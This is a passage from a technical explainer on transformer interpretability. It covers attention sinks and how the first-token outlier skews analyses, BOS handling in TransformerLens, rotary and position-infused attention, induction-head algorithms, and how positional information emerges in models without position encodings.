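Researchers disagree about why training produces sinks. One explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still put its weight somewhere. Value vectors at position 0 in GPT-2 small are short, so a head that attends there adds little to the stream. In a 2025 version of this idea, sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging over tokens makes their vectors too similar.

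Sun and colleagues propose instead that heads need a constant term and store it in a token that every later position can attend to. They trained small GPT-2 models in which each head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. Massive activations disappeared, and the models performed as well as the standard one. When the extra key and value were fixed at zero, massive activations remained. That variant lets a head assign attention weight without adding anything to the output, so the result counts against the idea that heads only need a way to do nothing. The models were small and trained on about two billion tokens, so the result may not hold for larger models trained on more data.

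Ruscio and colleagues describe sinks as stabilizers that carry the identity of the first token and nothing about the rest of the text. A classifier trained to predict a text's topic did no better than chance on the vectors that received the most attention. The causal mask makes this nearly inevitable for a sink at position 0, because the vector there can depend only on its own token. The result still rules out interpreting a sink as a summary of the text.

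A sink can form without a massive activation. In another experiment from the blog post, the model learned a separate vector for each layer to replace the first token's vector after the MLP. The entries of these vectors stayed between −3 and 3, but the first token still received substantial attention. A few entries were much larger than the rest, so after LayerNorm the vectors looked much like massive activations. An analyst can therefore find a sink at a position with an ordinary norm.

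### What one outlier does to an analysis

LayerNorm works on each token separately, so the length of the vector at position 0 does not disturb the model's normalisation of other tokens. It does disturb any statistic that pools positions. Take a text of 128 tokens in which 127 vectors have a norm of 100 and the vector at position 0 has a norm of 3,000. Its share of the total squared norm is

$$\frac{3000^2}{3000^2 + 127 \times 100^2} = \frac{9{,}000{,}000}{10{,}270{,}000} \approx 87.6\%$$

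The share depends on the length of the text and on the layer, because ordinary norms grow with depth. With position 0 held at 3,000:

| Tokens in the text | Share if ordinary norm is 100 | Share if ordinary norm is 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| 128 | 87.6% | 30.7% |
| 1,024 | 46.8% | 5.2% |

The problem is worst for short prompts, which are common in interpretability work. Adding more texts of the same length doesn't help, since each text also has a first token.

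Including position 0 in an average over positions shifts the mean vector towards the outlier, by about $3000/128 \approx 23$ in the 128-token example. Subtracting this mean adds the same error to every token's vector, and the error is almost a quarter as long as an ordinary vector.

The first principal component almost entirely reflects position 0. In the example, it accounts for at least 87.6 per cent of the total sum of squares without centring. Centring lowers this only to about 87.5 per cent if the ordinary vectors average to zero. The component then separates the first token from the other 127, which the analyst already knew to be different, and any structure among those 127 has to appear in the later components.

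Reconstruction error can be misleadingly low or high. A method that reproduced position 0 perfectly and returned zero for every other token would still capture 87.6 per cent of the squared norm. But a 10 per cent error at position 0 adds $300^2 = 90{,}000$ to the squared error, as much as a 27 per cent error on each of the other tokens adds in total. A squared-error training objective therefore rewards accuracy on one nearly constant vector, which is a reason to leave the BOS token out when training sparse autoencoders.

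### Dropping, rescaling or separating position 0

The simplest remedy is to run the model on the whole text and exclude position 0 from the statistics. The token must stay in the input because later heads rely on it. However, the statistics will no longer describe a vector to which many heads give most of their attention, so an analyst who studies only positions 1 and above can see the sink's effect in the heads' outputs but not its source.

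Leaving out position 0 removes GPT-2's massive activations, but this isn't enough for every model. Mixtral-8x7B has massive activations at punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of". For such models, leaving out vectors whose norm exceeds a threshold is safer, though the analyst should report which tokens this removed. Even in GPT-2, position 1 looks slightly unusual, so it is worth checking whether a result changes when that position is left out too.

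Rescaling every vector to unit length keeps position 0 in the data but limits its influence. In a text of 128 tokens, its share of the total squared norm falls from 87.6 per cent to $1/128$, or 0.8 per cent. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* used this method for its plots of position, and also plotted the unscaled vectors with position 0 left out. The two sets of plots looked nearly identical for GPT-2. Rescaling discards all differences in length between ordinary tokens, so it is unsuitable when the size of an activation matters, though it works for questions about direction.

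The third option is to analyse position 0 separately. This takes little work with a fixed BOS token, because the residual vector at position 0 is then the same for every prompt, so GPT-2 small has only one to analyse after each of its twelve layers. Applying LayerNorm to this vector and multiplying by a head's $W_V W_O$ gives what the head writes when it attends only to the first token. The head's output is that result times the attention weight on the first token, plus the contributions of the other tokens. Subtracting the first term leaves what the head took from the text. Without a BOS token, the vector at position 0 differs for each possible first token.

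### Whether to prepend a BOS token

GPT-2 has no dedicated BOS token. Its Hugging Face configuration uses the same ID, 50256, for the BOS and end-of-text tokens, so prepending BOS means starting the input with the marker for the end of a document.

TransformerLens prepends a BOS token by default, except for BLOOM models. The *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documentation explains that heads often use the first position as a "resting position", even in models not trained with a BOS token, and so lose information about the first token. It adds that prepending BOS seems to give better results in practice. Version 3.0, which TransformerLens (2026) announced in April, introduced a new way of loading models that keeps this default.

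By default, the library adds a BOS token to text but not to token IDs supplied by the user, so two scripts that look equivalent can give the model different inputs. The default will also insert a BOS token in the middle of a prompt if the user runs the first half, stores its keys and values, and then passes in the second half as text. The documentation warns against this.

The stated reason fits what LayerNorm does to the vector at position 0. Without BOS, the first word of the text takes that position, and later layers can barely use its content. In several models, including GPT-2, a word's vector resembles its usual vectors in running text much more closely when another token precedes it than when it comes first. Even a randomly chosen token such as "Plugin" helps, so much of the benefit comes from moving the word off position 0. BOS works best in Google's Gemma models.

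Prepending BOS uses one of GPT-2's 1,024 positions and limits the analysis to one kind of context, the start of a new document. A study of how people run the model may need to omit BOS if they omit it.

### Why results with and without BOS differ

Adding BOS shifts every text token by one position, so each receives the next row of $W_{pos}$. This should matter little over most of the context, where neighbouring rows are very similar. It can matter more among the first few rows, and the first text token changes most because it no longer receives row 0.

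Heads that attend to the first token also read the same vector in every text when there is a BOS token, but a vector that varies somewhat with the first word when there isn't. Ruscio and colleagues compared what each head wrote at position 64 across different texts. In Llama-3.2-1B, which adds BOS automatically, the outputs of the tenth of heads that attended most to the first token had an average cosine of 0.66, against 0.14 for the tenth that attended least. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS, the averages were 0.40 for the tenth that attended most and 0.49 for the tenth that attended least. The first word can thus affect a vector sixty tokens later even if it is unrelated to the text there. In GPT-2, the massive activation probably keeps this effect small after layer 2.

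In some models, BOS changes which token becomes the outlier. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B without BOS has its massive activations at the first full stop. With BOS at the start, they move to the BOS token. In Llama-2, the outlier depends on the starting position instead, while in Llama-3.2-1B the sink follows the BOS token if the experimenter moves it. An analyst who routinely leaves out position 0 would fail to exclude the outlier when running Mistral-7B without BOS.

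The largest difference comes from a model trained with BOS. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* tested whether this two-layer model, given A followed by B and later A again, would predict B. The model gave B an average probability of 0.055 when the text began with BOS and the first A was at position 1. With no BOS and the first A at position 0, the probability was 0.0000072, more than 7,000 times lower. An analyst who tested only the second arrangement might conclude that the model had never learned to copy.

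For GPT-2, replacing BOS with another token is a useful check because every later word keeps its position. If a result holds after this replacement but changes when the starting token is removed, the cause is probably the shift in position or the loss of the first word's content.

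## Models that give position only to queries and keys

*Shortformer* uses a method it calls position-infused attention, which adds position vectors only to the inputs of the queries and keys. As with rotary embedding, the residual stream starts without positional information. This makes the first layer much easier to analyse and rules out one of the two known ways for a transformer to repeat a sequence it has already seen.

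### Position-infused attention

The original purpose of this design was speed, not interpretability. A model with a limited input length has to process a long text in segments, and the first tokens of each segment have little earlier text to draw on. About 94 per cent of tokens can attend to more than 64 earlier ones when segments are 1,024 tokens long, but only half can when segments are 128 tokens long. Moving the window forward one token at a time avoids this problem but requires recomputing the window for every prediction. *Shortformer* found this to be almost 300 times slower for a window of 3,072 tokens.

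A remedy that takes less computation is to store the vectors from the previous segment and let the new tokens attend to them, but additive position embeddings prevent this. Suppose segments are three tokens long, and the model processes the tokens d, e and f at positions 4, 5 and 6, after a stored segment at positions 1 to 3. When the next segment arrives, d, e and f become the stored segment and move to positions 1 to 3, while the new tokens take positions 4 to 6. In a GPT-2-style model, the stored vectors would still contain the position vectors for 4, 5 and 6, which the new tokens' vectors also contain.

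Position-infused attention leaves the position vector $p_i$ out of the vectors the model stores. Each layer adds $p_i$ to the queries and keys instead, so a stored vector can take a new position each time the model reuses it. The best model with this scheme generated text nine times as fast as the baseline. Transformer-XL, an earlier design, solved the same problem with relative position embeddings, but these need two dot products for every attention score and slowed inference by 22 per cent in *Shortformer*'s tests.

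Strictly, "Shortformer" refers to a complete recipe that combines position-infused attention with stored vectors and a first stage of training on shorter segments. The "shortformer" option in TransformerLens uses only the position scheme, and it learns its position vectors, as GPT-2 does, whereas the original used fixed sines and cosines. The library's source code, as listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), has a separate hook (a point where the user can read or change an activation) for the sum that goes into the queries and keys. The activation at that hook includes the position vector, but the residual stream does not.

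The scheme still encodes absolute position, since $p_i$ depends on the index $i$. A head that attends to a relative position, such as "one token back", has to learn the matching rotation as part of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Elhage and colleagues note that this is possible with sinusoidal vectors. Rotary embedding builds the rotation into the architecture, so heads don't have to learn it.

### Rotary embedding

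RoPE works on two-dimensional pieces of the queries and keys. For one piece with rotation speed $\theta$, the query $q$ at position $i$ becomes $R(i\theta)\,q$ and the key $k$ at position $j$ becomes $R(j\theta)\,k$, where

$$R(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix}$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so $R(a)^{\top} = R(-a)$, and successive rotations add, so $R(a)R(b) = R(a+b)$. The dot product of the rotated vectors is therefore

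$$\big(R(i\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(j\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top} R(i\theta)^{\top} R(j\theta)\, k = q^{\top} R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, k$$

The two positions have dropped out, and only the distance between them is left.

Take $\theta = 30°$, $q = (2, 0)$ and $k = (0, 1)$, with the query at position 5 and the key at position 4. The query turns by 150° and becomes $(-1.73, 1)$. The key turns by 120° and becomes $(-0.87, -0.5)$. Their dot product is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. If both tokens stand a hundred positions later, the rotated query is $(0, -2)$ and the rotated key is $(0.87, -0.5)$, and the dot product is again 1. For a key $d$ tokens back, the score in this example is

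$$s = 2\cos(90° - 30°\,d)$$

which rises from 0 at distance zero to 2 at a distance of three tokens, then falls, and repeats every twelve tokens.

The unrotated dot product here is 0, which would suggest that the head ignores this key. The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, commonly used in interpretability work, has the same limitation in a rotary model because it describes the score only at distance zero. Every other distance has its own matrix, with a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^{\top}$.

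A real head adds the scores from many such pieces, each with its own speed. The speeds form a geometric sequence. For a head of dimension $d_h$ and a base $b$, usually 10,000, piece number $r$ turns by

$$\theta_r = b^{-2(r-1)/d_h} \quad \text{radians per token}, \qquad r = 1, \dots, d_h/2$$

Google's Gemma 7B has 128 pieces per head, the fastest of which completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 58,000. Two distances that give the same score in one piece usually give different scores in others. Some models, including Llama 3, raise the base to 500,000, which slows nearly all the pieces.

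Rotation is one of very few possible choices. In a blog post, the trading firm Jane Street works out which position schemes transform queries and keys linearly, depend only on distance and vary smoothly with it. Shifting a key by $s$ tokens and then by $t$ must have the same effect as shifting it by $s + t$. Almost nothing satisfies that condition except rotations, exponential decay with distance and combinations of the two. The remaining cases involve terms that grow as a power of the distance, and ALiBi turns out to be one of them. To subtract a penalty $m$ for each token of distance $t$, it is enough to give the query two extra entries $(-m, 0)$ and the key two extra entries $(0, 1)$:

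$$\begin{pmatrix} -m & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = -mt$$

Implementing ALiBi this way would be impractical, but the result justifies grouping it with the query-key-only schemes. ALiBi is also the easiest of them to analyse, because the penalty is the same for every pair of tokens at a given distance, whereas in RoPE the effect of distance depends on the content of the query and key.

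### What the analyst gains

The first vector in the stream now depends on the token alone:

$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i]$$

The token "bank" enters the first layer as the same vector at position 10 and at position 600, so a detector applied to that vector gives the same reading at both. The LayerNorm scale in the first attention layer also depends only on the token, whereas in GPT-2 it depends on both token and position. Elhage and colleagues could therefore apply LayerNorm once to each row of the embedding matrix and then ignore it. Doing the same in GPT-2 would require one vector for each pair of token and position, or about 51 million vectors.

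The same holds for what a first-layer head moves. With $N$ for LayerNorm and biases left out, the head writes

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\; N(W_E[t_j])\,W_V W_O$$

Everything to the right of $a_{ij}$ is a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Position can change only how much of each vector the head adds. This let Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer models with tables of token triples, such as "keep … in mind", where attending from "in" back to "keep" raises the probability of "mind". In GPT-2, the vector for "keep" would also depend on its position.

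The MLPs receive no position vector, but the residual stream is guaranteed to be free of positional information only until the first attention layer writes its output. *Shortformer* claims only that the outputs contain no "explicit" positional information.

Comparisons of content in a rotary head should use the queries and keys from before the rotation. TransformerLens has one hook before the rotation and another after it. In the worked example, the key is $(0, 1)$ at both positions before rotation. After rotation, the two keys have a cosine similarity of −0.5, and an analyst comparing them might conclude that the same word had nearly opposite meanings in the two places.

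### Two ways to build an induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Ada" was followed by "Byron" earlier in a text and "Ada" comes up again, the head finds the earlier "Ada" and predicts "Byron". Elhage and colleagues found that such heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they don't depend on which words usually go together. If the current token has not occurred before, the heads attend to the first token and do nothing.

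The head must attend to the token after the earlier "Ada", but nothing about the word "Byron" itself marks it as that token. Two heads in successive layers can solve this in at least two ways. Suppose "Ada Byron" occupies positions 4 and 5, and "Ada" occurs again at position 20.

| Step | Previous-token algorithm | Pointer algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | At position 5, attends one token back and copies the content "Ada" into a spare part of the stream | At position 20, attends to the earlier "Ada" and copies its position vector $p_4$ into a spare part of the stream |
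| Query of the induction head at position 20 | "Ada", from the token itself | $p_5$, obtained by moving the copied $p_4$ one step forward |
| Key at position 5 | "Ada", from the copied content | $p_5$, the token's own position vector |
| Result | Attends to position 5 and copies "Byron" | Attends to position 5 and copies "Byron" |

In the first case, the earlier head changes the keys of the induction head, and in the second it changes the queries. If $W_V'$ and $W_O'$ belong to the earlier head, the terms that produce the match are

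$$\big(x_{20}W_Q\big)\cdot\big(x_4 W_V' W_O' W_K\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big(p_4 W_V' W_O' W_Q\big)\cdot\big(p_5 W_K\big)$$

The pointer algorithm treats position vectors as addresses. A set of exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, covers the weights it needs. The earlier head uses part of its queries and keys to match content and another part to avoid attending to the current position, since otherwise the second "Ada" would attend to itself. It then copies the largest components of the position vector. The induction head rotates the copied vector to move it one token forward, which is possible with a sinusoidal code or a helix like GPT-2's.

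The earlier head can copy $p_4$ only if its values contain $p_4$. GPT-2's first-layer values do, because the position vector is in the residual stream. With position-infused attention or RoPE, $W_V$ receives no position vector, so the head cannot copy one. The tutorial *induction heads illustrated* notes that transformers seem able to work out positions without being given them, and that a model could in theory copy this reconstructed information, but it reports no known evidence that any model does.

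Elhage and colleagues found the previous-token algorithm in their two-layer model. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back, and it supplied the keys of the induction heads. A later correction to the analysis showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head attending to the last several tokens. The model used position-infused attention, which rules out the pointer algorithm by design, so the result cannot show which algorithm GPT-2 would learn. An analyst could investigate this in GPT-2 by removing the position vectors from the input to the early layers' values while leaving queries and keys alone. This should disrupt copying that relies on pointers but leave copying that relies on previous-token heads largely intact.

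The pointer algorithm would also complicate removing position from the stream. If GPT-2 uses it, the vector at position 20 contains two kinds of positional information: the token's own position and the address of an earlier token. Subtracting $p_{20}$ removes only the token's own position. Averaging over many texts would not isolate the address either, because the address differs from one text to the next.

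### Whether induction heads form more easily

Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, has observed that models with shortformer-style position embeddings form induction heads more easily than models with position vectors in the stream, and says he added the option to the library mainly for this reason. He is not entirely sure why this happens, but he hypothesizes that a GPT-2-style model has two ways to form an induction head and a shortformer-style model has only one.

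It isn't clear why an extra route would slow learning. Perhaps a model that has half of each circuit already gets some of the benefit, which would weaken the training signal to complete either. However, *induction heads illustrated* reports that the pointer version seems to form less readily than the previous-token version. If so, the pointer version should not compete much with the other.

A simpler possible explanation is that position-infused attention supplies a clean position vector at every layer, which might make heads that attend to the previous token easier to learn, whether or not the values also receive position. In GPT-2, the position vector is added once and then shares the residual stream with everything that later layers write. A training experiment could distinguish the two explanations by comparing a model that adds position vectors only to the queries and keys at every layer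 with one that also adds them to the values. If induction heads formed equally early in both, the pointer route would not be the cause.

### How heads use the rotary frequencies

When Su and colleagues introduced RoPE in 2021, they argued that it helps because attention scores decay with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues dispute this in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). Su and colleagues' argument depends on the query and key already pointing the same way, so that rotation can only turn them apart. If they start out misaligned, rotation can bring them together, as in the worked example, where the score rises over the first three tokens. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention at exactly that distance. They also prove that for random queries and keys with normally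 distributed entries, the average score is zero at every distance.

"Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?" measured the length of each two-dimensional piece of the queries and keys in Gemma 7B, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, to find out which rotation speeds a trained model relies on. A piece can contribute at most the product of its query and key lengths to an attention score. In every layer, the slowly rotating pieces were on average much longer than the fast ones. Fast pieces were prominent mainly in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, had no such pattern, so the rotation is the likely cause. Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent results.

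The heads that used fast rotation attended to tokens based on their position. Two of the sixteen heads in the first layer stood out for using it, and Barbero and colleagues identify both as positional heads. Gemma's positional patterns include attending to the previous token and, in the last layer, to the current token.

Barbero and colleagues also show how RoPE makes a previous-token head possible. If every token has the same key, and the query is that key turned back by one step, the fastest piece gives a token $d$ places back the score

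$$s = c\,\cos(d - 1)$$

where the angle is in radians and $c$ depends on the lengths of the two vectors. The previous token scores $c$, and the tokens on either side of it score $0.54c$. A value of $c = 1.5$ is enough to give the previous token twice the attention weight of either neighbour.

One fast piece is not quite enough in practice. It turns almost full circle in six tokens, so the token seven places back scores $0.96c$, and the head needs a larger $c$ or other pieces as well. However, no whole number of one-radian steps adds up to a whole number of turns, so no other token ties with the previous one, and the head can make the pattern arbitrarily sharp by increasing $c$. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without a position encoding cannot do this.

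Slow pieces are better suited to matching content. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, a key a thousand tokens back has turned by only 0.1 radians, which lowers the score of a perfect match by half a per cent. Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma uses these pieces to compare meanings. They also point out that the pieces cannot do this reliably over very long texts. After 30,000 tokens the key has turned by about 3 radians, and a perfect match scores almost as low as possible. Their remedy, p-RoPE, stops rotating the slowest pieces, and it improved the performance of two-billion-parameter models. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) notes that the gain came from keeping the fastest 75 per cent of the frequencies.

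Later work mostly supports this division. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) measured how much of each head's rotary interaction between queries and keys distinguishes "before" from "after". In three rotary models, this share correlated at 0.42 to 0.53 with how strongly the head attended to the previous token. For the high frequencies in the Llama model, the correlation was 0.68. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses only a small low-frequency part of the queries and keys to select tokens for heads that retrieve related text from far back.

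*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* offers causal evidence, though from a toy transformer with a single head. Controlling which frequencies the head could use changed its accuracy on tasks that depended only on position or only on content. Heads did well on the content tasks when they could use low frequencies. The paper also proves that, under its definitions, no head can be both fully positional and fully content-based.

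Fixed frequencies may also suit individual heads poorly. *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that heads with standard RoPE used only some of their frequencies, and that which ones they used depended on how far back they had to attend. With learned frequencies, heads used more of their dimensions and reached higher accuracy.

An analyst can quickly find candidate positional heads by measuring the lengths of the fast pieces. These lengths don't prove that a head is positional, since two long pieces at right angles contribute nothing to a score, and correlations of around 0.5 allow many exceptions. A better test is to run the model on random tokens and check where the head attends. The middle frequencies are also less well understood than the highest and lowest ones. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes that earlier accounts leave their role unresolved, and its analysis links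 retrieval and local position to different frequencies on either side of a band in the middle of the range.

### Models that mix rotary and position-free layers

While p-RoPE leaves part of every head without position, other models leave out position in whole layers. The 2025 open-weight models Llama 4 (Meta), SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) and Command A (Cohere) use RoPE in three of every four layers and no position encoding in the fourth. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* cites work from the same year that found that the two kinds of layer play different roles, and that restricting only the rotary layers to a window of nearby text improved performance on texts longer than those in training. Llama 4 and Command A restrict their rotary layers in this way and let their position-free layers attend to the whole text.

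Gemma 3 rotates queries and keys in every layer but, according to a comment in the TransformerLens code, uses a base of 10,000 in layers with local attention and one million in layers with global attention. A pair of dimensions with the same index can therefore rotate at different speeds in local and global layers, so an analyst comparing heads across layers should match pairs by speed rather than by index.

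In a position-free layer, the attention score is the plain dot product of query and key at every distance, so the single matrix $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ describes it completely, and the analyst can use the same tools as for GPT-2. The layer can still respond to position because its input has already passed through rotary layers. If one of its heads consistently attends more to recent tokens in random text, neither a rotation nor the words can be the cause, so the residual stream must already contain positional information that the head can use.

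## How position returns to the residual stream

The causal mask alone can add positional information to the residual stream in a single layer, even if the model's embeddings contain none. Each token can attend to one more token than the token before it, and a head's output depends on how many tokens share its attention.

### A head that attends uniformly

Suppose a head gives the same score $s$ to every token the mask allows. The token at position $i$ can attend to positions 0 to $i$, which makes $i+1$ tokens, so the softmax gives each of them the weight

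$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s}}{(i+1)\,e^{s}} = \frac{1}{i+1}$$

The first token therefore receives a weight of 0.5 from position 1, 0.1 from position 9 and 0.01 from position 99. The head writes

$$\text{output}_i = \frac{1}{i+1}\big(v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_i\big)\, W_O$$

Suppose every text begins with a BOS token whose value has a component that no other token's value has. The size of this component in the output is then proportional to $1/(i+1)$, whatever the text. A later head or MLP that reads this direction gets a number that depends only on position.

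*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves this with explicit weights. The proof uses three entries of the residual stream. The first is 1 for every token, and the keys depend only on this entry, so all attention scores are equal. The second is 1 for the BOS token and 0 for all others, and the values depend only on this entry. The third starts at 0 and receives the head's output, which is exactly $1/(i+1)$ at position $i$. The first MLP can then convert this number into the position.

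Later layers can then compute distances. If a query at position $i$ has the spare entries $(-i, 1)$ and a key at position $j$ has $(1, j)$, their dot product is $-(i-j)$, which is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove more generally that every layer after the first can add a term to its attention scores that depends only on distance.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The signal also fades quickly. Moving from position 1 to position 2 changes the first token's weight by 0.17, but moving from 99 to 100 changes it by only 0.0001. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that this kind of signal is weaker than what additive position embeddings allow.

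A head can also signal position without attending uniformly. If the first token scores $c$ higher than every other token, its weight at position $i$ is $e^{c}/(e^{c}+i)$. With $c = 4$, the weight falls to a half at about position 55, compared with position 1 under uniform attention, so a head with an attention sink can signal position over a longer range.

### Models trained without position encodings

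Haviv and colleagues looked for positional information in trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and sequences of 1,024 tokens. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts a token's position from its residual-stream vector. In the model without position encodings, the first layer's probe performed at chance. Within four layers, the probes predicted position better than those for the ALiBi model, and by the middle of the network they did about as well as those for the model with learned position vectors. Their errors were larger for later tokens. In the last layers, errors grew again for every type of model.

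Models with no positional encoding and models with learned position vectors differed by only 0.03 to 0.11 in perplexity at every size from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Models with ALiBi had lower perplexity than those with no encoding, by 2.2 at the smallest size and 0.6 at the largest.

To find out whether the model uses word order, Haviv and colleagues chose a token at random and shuffled the tokens before it. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the predictions depend on order, but not that they depend on absolute position. Shuffling also breaks up phrases and gives the model text unlike its training data.

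Trained heads may use the recovered positions mainly as distances. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns across models that had about 107 million weights each but different position schemes. The model without position encodings had patterns most like those of a model with T5's distance-based bias, and least like those of the models with additive or rotary embeddings. The comparison used only the best-matching pair of heads in each layer, so one similar pair per layer was enough to make two models look alike.

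In the same experiments, the model without encodings performed best on inputs longer than those in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* found instead that additive embeddings do better, both in theory and in experiments. It attributes the conflict to how Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their additive models, which was only on the earliest positions, so the vectors for later positions never appeared in training.

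### Variance and similarity

Positional information exists even before training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) froze a transformer with random weights, fed it random vectors instead of words, and trained only a probe to predict position. The sequences had 512 positions, so always guessing the middle would give an average error of 128. The probe's error was lower, and it fell as the number of layers grew.

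Chi and colleagues trace the signal to the variance of the attention output. With random initial weights all scores are close to zero, so every head attends almost uniformly, and an average of $n$ independent vectors has $1/n$ of the variance of one. If the stream has $d$ dimensions and the weights have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each entry of the attention output in the first layer has the variance

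$$\text{Var}(\text{output}_i) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{i+1}$$

With $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the variance is 0.094 at position 0, 0.00094 at position 99 and 0.00018 at position 511.

LayerNorm might seem to erase this difference, but it scales the sum of the attention output and the token's own embedding, and the embedding has the same variance, $\sigma^2 = 0.0004$, at every position. The embedding's share of the total variance is

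$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4/(i+1)}$$

which rises from 0.4 per cent at position 0 to 30 per cent at position 99 and 68 per cent at position 511. LayerNorm preserves these proportions. In an untrained model, a detector for a word will therefore respond more strongly to the same word later in the text.

In a fully trained model without position encodings, the lowest layer still followed this pattern, with nearly even attention and variance that fell with position, but higher layers departed from it. The theory also assumes that all input vectors are independent. Real texts repeat words, so the averages should shrink more slowly than the formula predicts.

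Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different carrier, the similarity between neighbouring vectors. Two tokens next to each other average over almost the same set of earlier tokens. If the value vectors are at right angles and equally long, and attention is uniform, the outputs at positions $i$ and $k$, with $i < k$, have the cosine

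$$\cos(\text{output}_i, \text{output}_k) = \sqrt{\frac{i+1}{k+1}}$$

This is 0.995 for positions 99 and 100 but only 0.5 for positions 99 and 399.

Zuo and colleagues trained six-layer models to add numbers, reverse strings, find a digit in a string and identify a reordering. For a given token, they then measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector, where 0.5 is chance. The score was about 0.5 for the embeddings, 0.96 to 0.98 after the second layer and 0.76 to 0.85 after the last. The variances showed a weaker order, scoring 0.61 to 0.95 after the second layer and 0.43 to 0.85 after the last. Probes also predicted position better from similarity than from variance in almost every layer.

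Training therefore seems to weaken the variance signal more than the similarity signal. The inputs were short artificial strings of about 20 characters, so the result may not hold for long texts. Neither signal predicted position perfectly, and Zuo and colleagues doubt that the two together fully explain how the models solve their tasks. Still, the pattern means that clustering vectors by cosine similarity can group them by position even in a model with no position vectors.

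### Absolute position in rotary models

RoPE gives an attention head only the distance between two tokens. Ruscio and colleagues used 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens to measure how far trained rotary models depart from this. They studied Qwen-2.5-3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and models from the Llama 3 family.

For each head they sampled 4,000 pairs of a query position $i$ and a key position $j$, and fitted two regressions to the scores. The first predicts the score from distance alone, with a separate free value for each distance. The second adds terms for $i$ and $j$:

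$$s_{ij} = f(i-j) + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{ij} = f(i-j) + \beta_1 i + \beta_2 j + \varepsilon$$

The $R^2$ of a regression is the share of the variance that it explains. The measure of absolute position is the gain from the added terms:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$$

Because $f$ can take any shape, no effect of distance can be counted as an effect of absolute position. But at any fixed distance, $i$ and $j$ rise together, so the two added terms add only a linear trend along the text. The measure would largely miss an effect that oscillates with position, so it may understate how much absolute position matters.

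In the head with the largest effect in each model, absolute position explained 4.9 per cent of the variance beyond what distance explained in Llama-3.2-1B, 10.8 per cent in Qwen and 24.1 per cent in Mistral. The effect was statistically significant in all of the thirty highest heads in each model, but their median was below 5 per cent in every model, and most heads had much less. In Llama the average was 1.2 per cent on ordinary text and between 1.1 and 1.3 per cent on random tokens, so the effect does not depend on meaning.

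Ruscio and colleagues attribute the effect to two sources. One is the softmax denominator. If the scores depend only on distance, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with each new token. For a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens, the added terms soon become tiny and the denominator levels off. The other source is positional information already in the residual stream, which enters the queries and keys before the rotation.

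To separate the two, they changed the attention computation in every layer of the trained models. One change removed the rotation, another assigned the rotation speeds to the wrong dimensions, and a third removed the causal mask, so that every token could attend to the whole text. The average values of $\Delta R^2$ were:

| Model | Unchanged | No rotation | Scrambled speeds | No causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
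| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 | 0.0051 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 | 0.0014 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 | 0.0022 |

Disabling RoPE made the effect two to three times as large. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains positional information that the rotation normally obscures. Removing the mask reduced the effect by 64 to 91 per cent. Without a mask, every softmax denominator has the same number of terms, so they attribute the remaining effect to the residual stream and the reduction to the loss of the mask.

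The formula uses scores before the softmax, which don't include the softmax denominator. But removing the mask roughly halved the measure in Mistral's first layer, where the scores are computed directly from the embeddings and the mask cannot change them. The measurements therefore probably used the attention weights or their logarithms, which do include the denominator.

### Why the share of the mask varies

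The split between mask and stream assumes that the two contributions simply add up:

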